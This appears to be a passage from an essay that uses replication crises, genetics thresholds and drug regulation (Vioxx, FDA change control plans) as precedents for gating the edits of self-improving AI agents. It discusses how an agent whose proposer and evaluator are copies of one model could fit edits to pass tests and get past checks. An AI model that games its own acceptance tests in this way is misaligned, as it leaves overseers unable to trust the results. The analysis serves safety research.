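Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues disputed the low figure in 2016. They argued that some repeats differed from the originals in important ways and that the project had underestimated how often repeats of true effects would fail by chance. Members of the collaboration replied that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings. An edit that fails a statistical test isn't necessarily harmful, just as a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

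Later projects used larger samples or covered other fields. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated laboratory experiments in economics, and in 2018 they repeated social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Many Labs 2, also from 2018, retested 28 psychology findings in dozens of laboratories. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology reported its results in 2021.

| Project | Successful repeats | Typical size of the new effect |
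|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 36% | half the original |
| Camerer, economics | 11 of 18 | two thirds |
| Camerer, *Nature* and *Science* | 13 of 21 | half |
| Many Labs 2 | 15 of 28 | a quarter |
| Cancer Biology | 46% | 15% |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because the projects chose studies differently and the cancer project judged success by several criteria together. The drop in effect size is more consistent across projects. Journals favour significant results, and a noisy study of a small effect usually reaches significance only when chance inflates its estimate. A gate that installs whatever scores well exaggerates its gains for the same reason.

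The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but finished only 50 from 23 papers. None of the 193 had a published description detailed enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors.

Scientists can build on false findings for years. Researchers published hundreds of studies of supposed depression genes, most with small samples. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes in samples of up to 443,264 people, and found that these genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

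Geneticists had by then adopted a much stricter threshold for searches across the whole genome. They usually require a p-value below $5\times10^{-8}$, which divides a 5% error rate among about a million independent tests. Findings that meet this threshold have generally replicated in new samples. This is good evidence that an error budget works when most candidates are worthless, though geneticists also needed samples hundreds of times larger.

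### Drugs and medical software

Drug regulators require successive tests before approving a drug. Phase 1 trials look for dangerous effects in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 trials give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands. An industry analysis covering 2011–2020 found that only 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 were approved in the United States, and that 42% of the drugs that reached phase 3 failed there.

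The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two convincing trials. If each has a 2.5% chance of favouring a useless drug, both will do so one time in 1,600. But Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that for new drugs approved between 2005 and 2012, 37% of the approved uses rested on a single main trial.

A drug can also pass a test of the wrong outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A trial that measured deaths enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. In that trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

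Other harms appear only after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, after trials in about 5,000 patients had shown no increase in heart attacks. A larger trial found signs of this risk in 2000. Its maker, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as on placebo. By then about 80 million people had taken it.

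Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, but 71 (32%) had some safety event, usually a new warning. The approval process works partly because doctors and regulators keep looking for harm after a drug is approved.

Medical software is a closer precedent, because its makers want to keep changing it. The FDA's 2019 proposal for approving updates in advance led to its predetermined change control plans. In 2020 the agency authorised heart-ultrasound software with such a plan, and at the end of 2022 Congress gave the plans a basis in law. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

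- A description of the modifications, which should be few, specific and possible to verify.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification and of their combined effect.

A company with an approved plan can make a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol. The software must keep its intended use, and significant changes outside the plan generally need a new review. For example, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new type of machine, but it wouldn't let the software start diagnosing a different disease.

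Such a plan is much like an acceptance rule that outsiders approve before the loop begins. But it also fixes in advance what may change, which an open-ended self-improving agent can't do. The plans are too recent to show how well software performs after many approved updates, and a badly chosen margin could still lead to bio-creep.

### How far the precedents apply to fast self-change

These cases show that a gate that makes many errors can still produce lasting improvement. Stockfish is another example, since its tests have allowed steady gains without proof. But most of these cases had conditions that a self-improving agent may lack.

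One difference is that mutations arise without regard to the environment that will test them, whereas a language model can read its failed tasks and write an edit to fit them. That makes the agent more like a scientist who wants a publishable result, so Simmons and colleagues' 61% false-positive rate is a better warning about its error rate than Kimura's formula. In science, rivals who gain by exposing mistakes partly compensate for this, but an agent whose proposer and evaluator are copies of the same model has no such rival.

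Self-improving systems can also change faster than science corrects its errors. Seven years passed between the 2008 psychology studies and the report on their replications, and Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years. At its pace of 80 rounds in two weeks, the Darwin Gödel Machine would try about 10,000 more edits in the time it took to withdraw Vioxx, and many of them could depend on an earlier faulty edit.

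Faster testing helps only with faults that tests can reveal quickly. Some of the harm from Vioxx appeared only after many months of use. Hypermutators had more gains than losses on other foods at 20,000 generations, but their performance on those foods had declined by 50,000. A developer could hold back each version until such slow effects had time to appear, as regulators do with drugs, but each round of self-improvement would then take at least as long as the slowest test.
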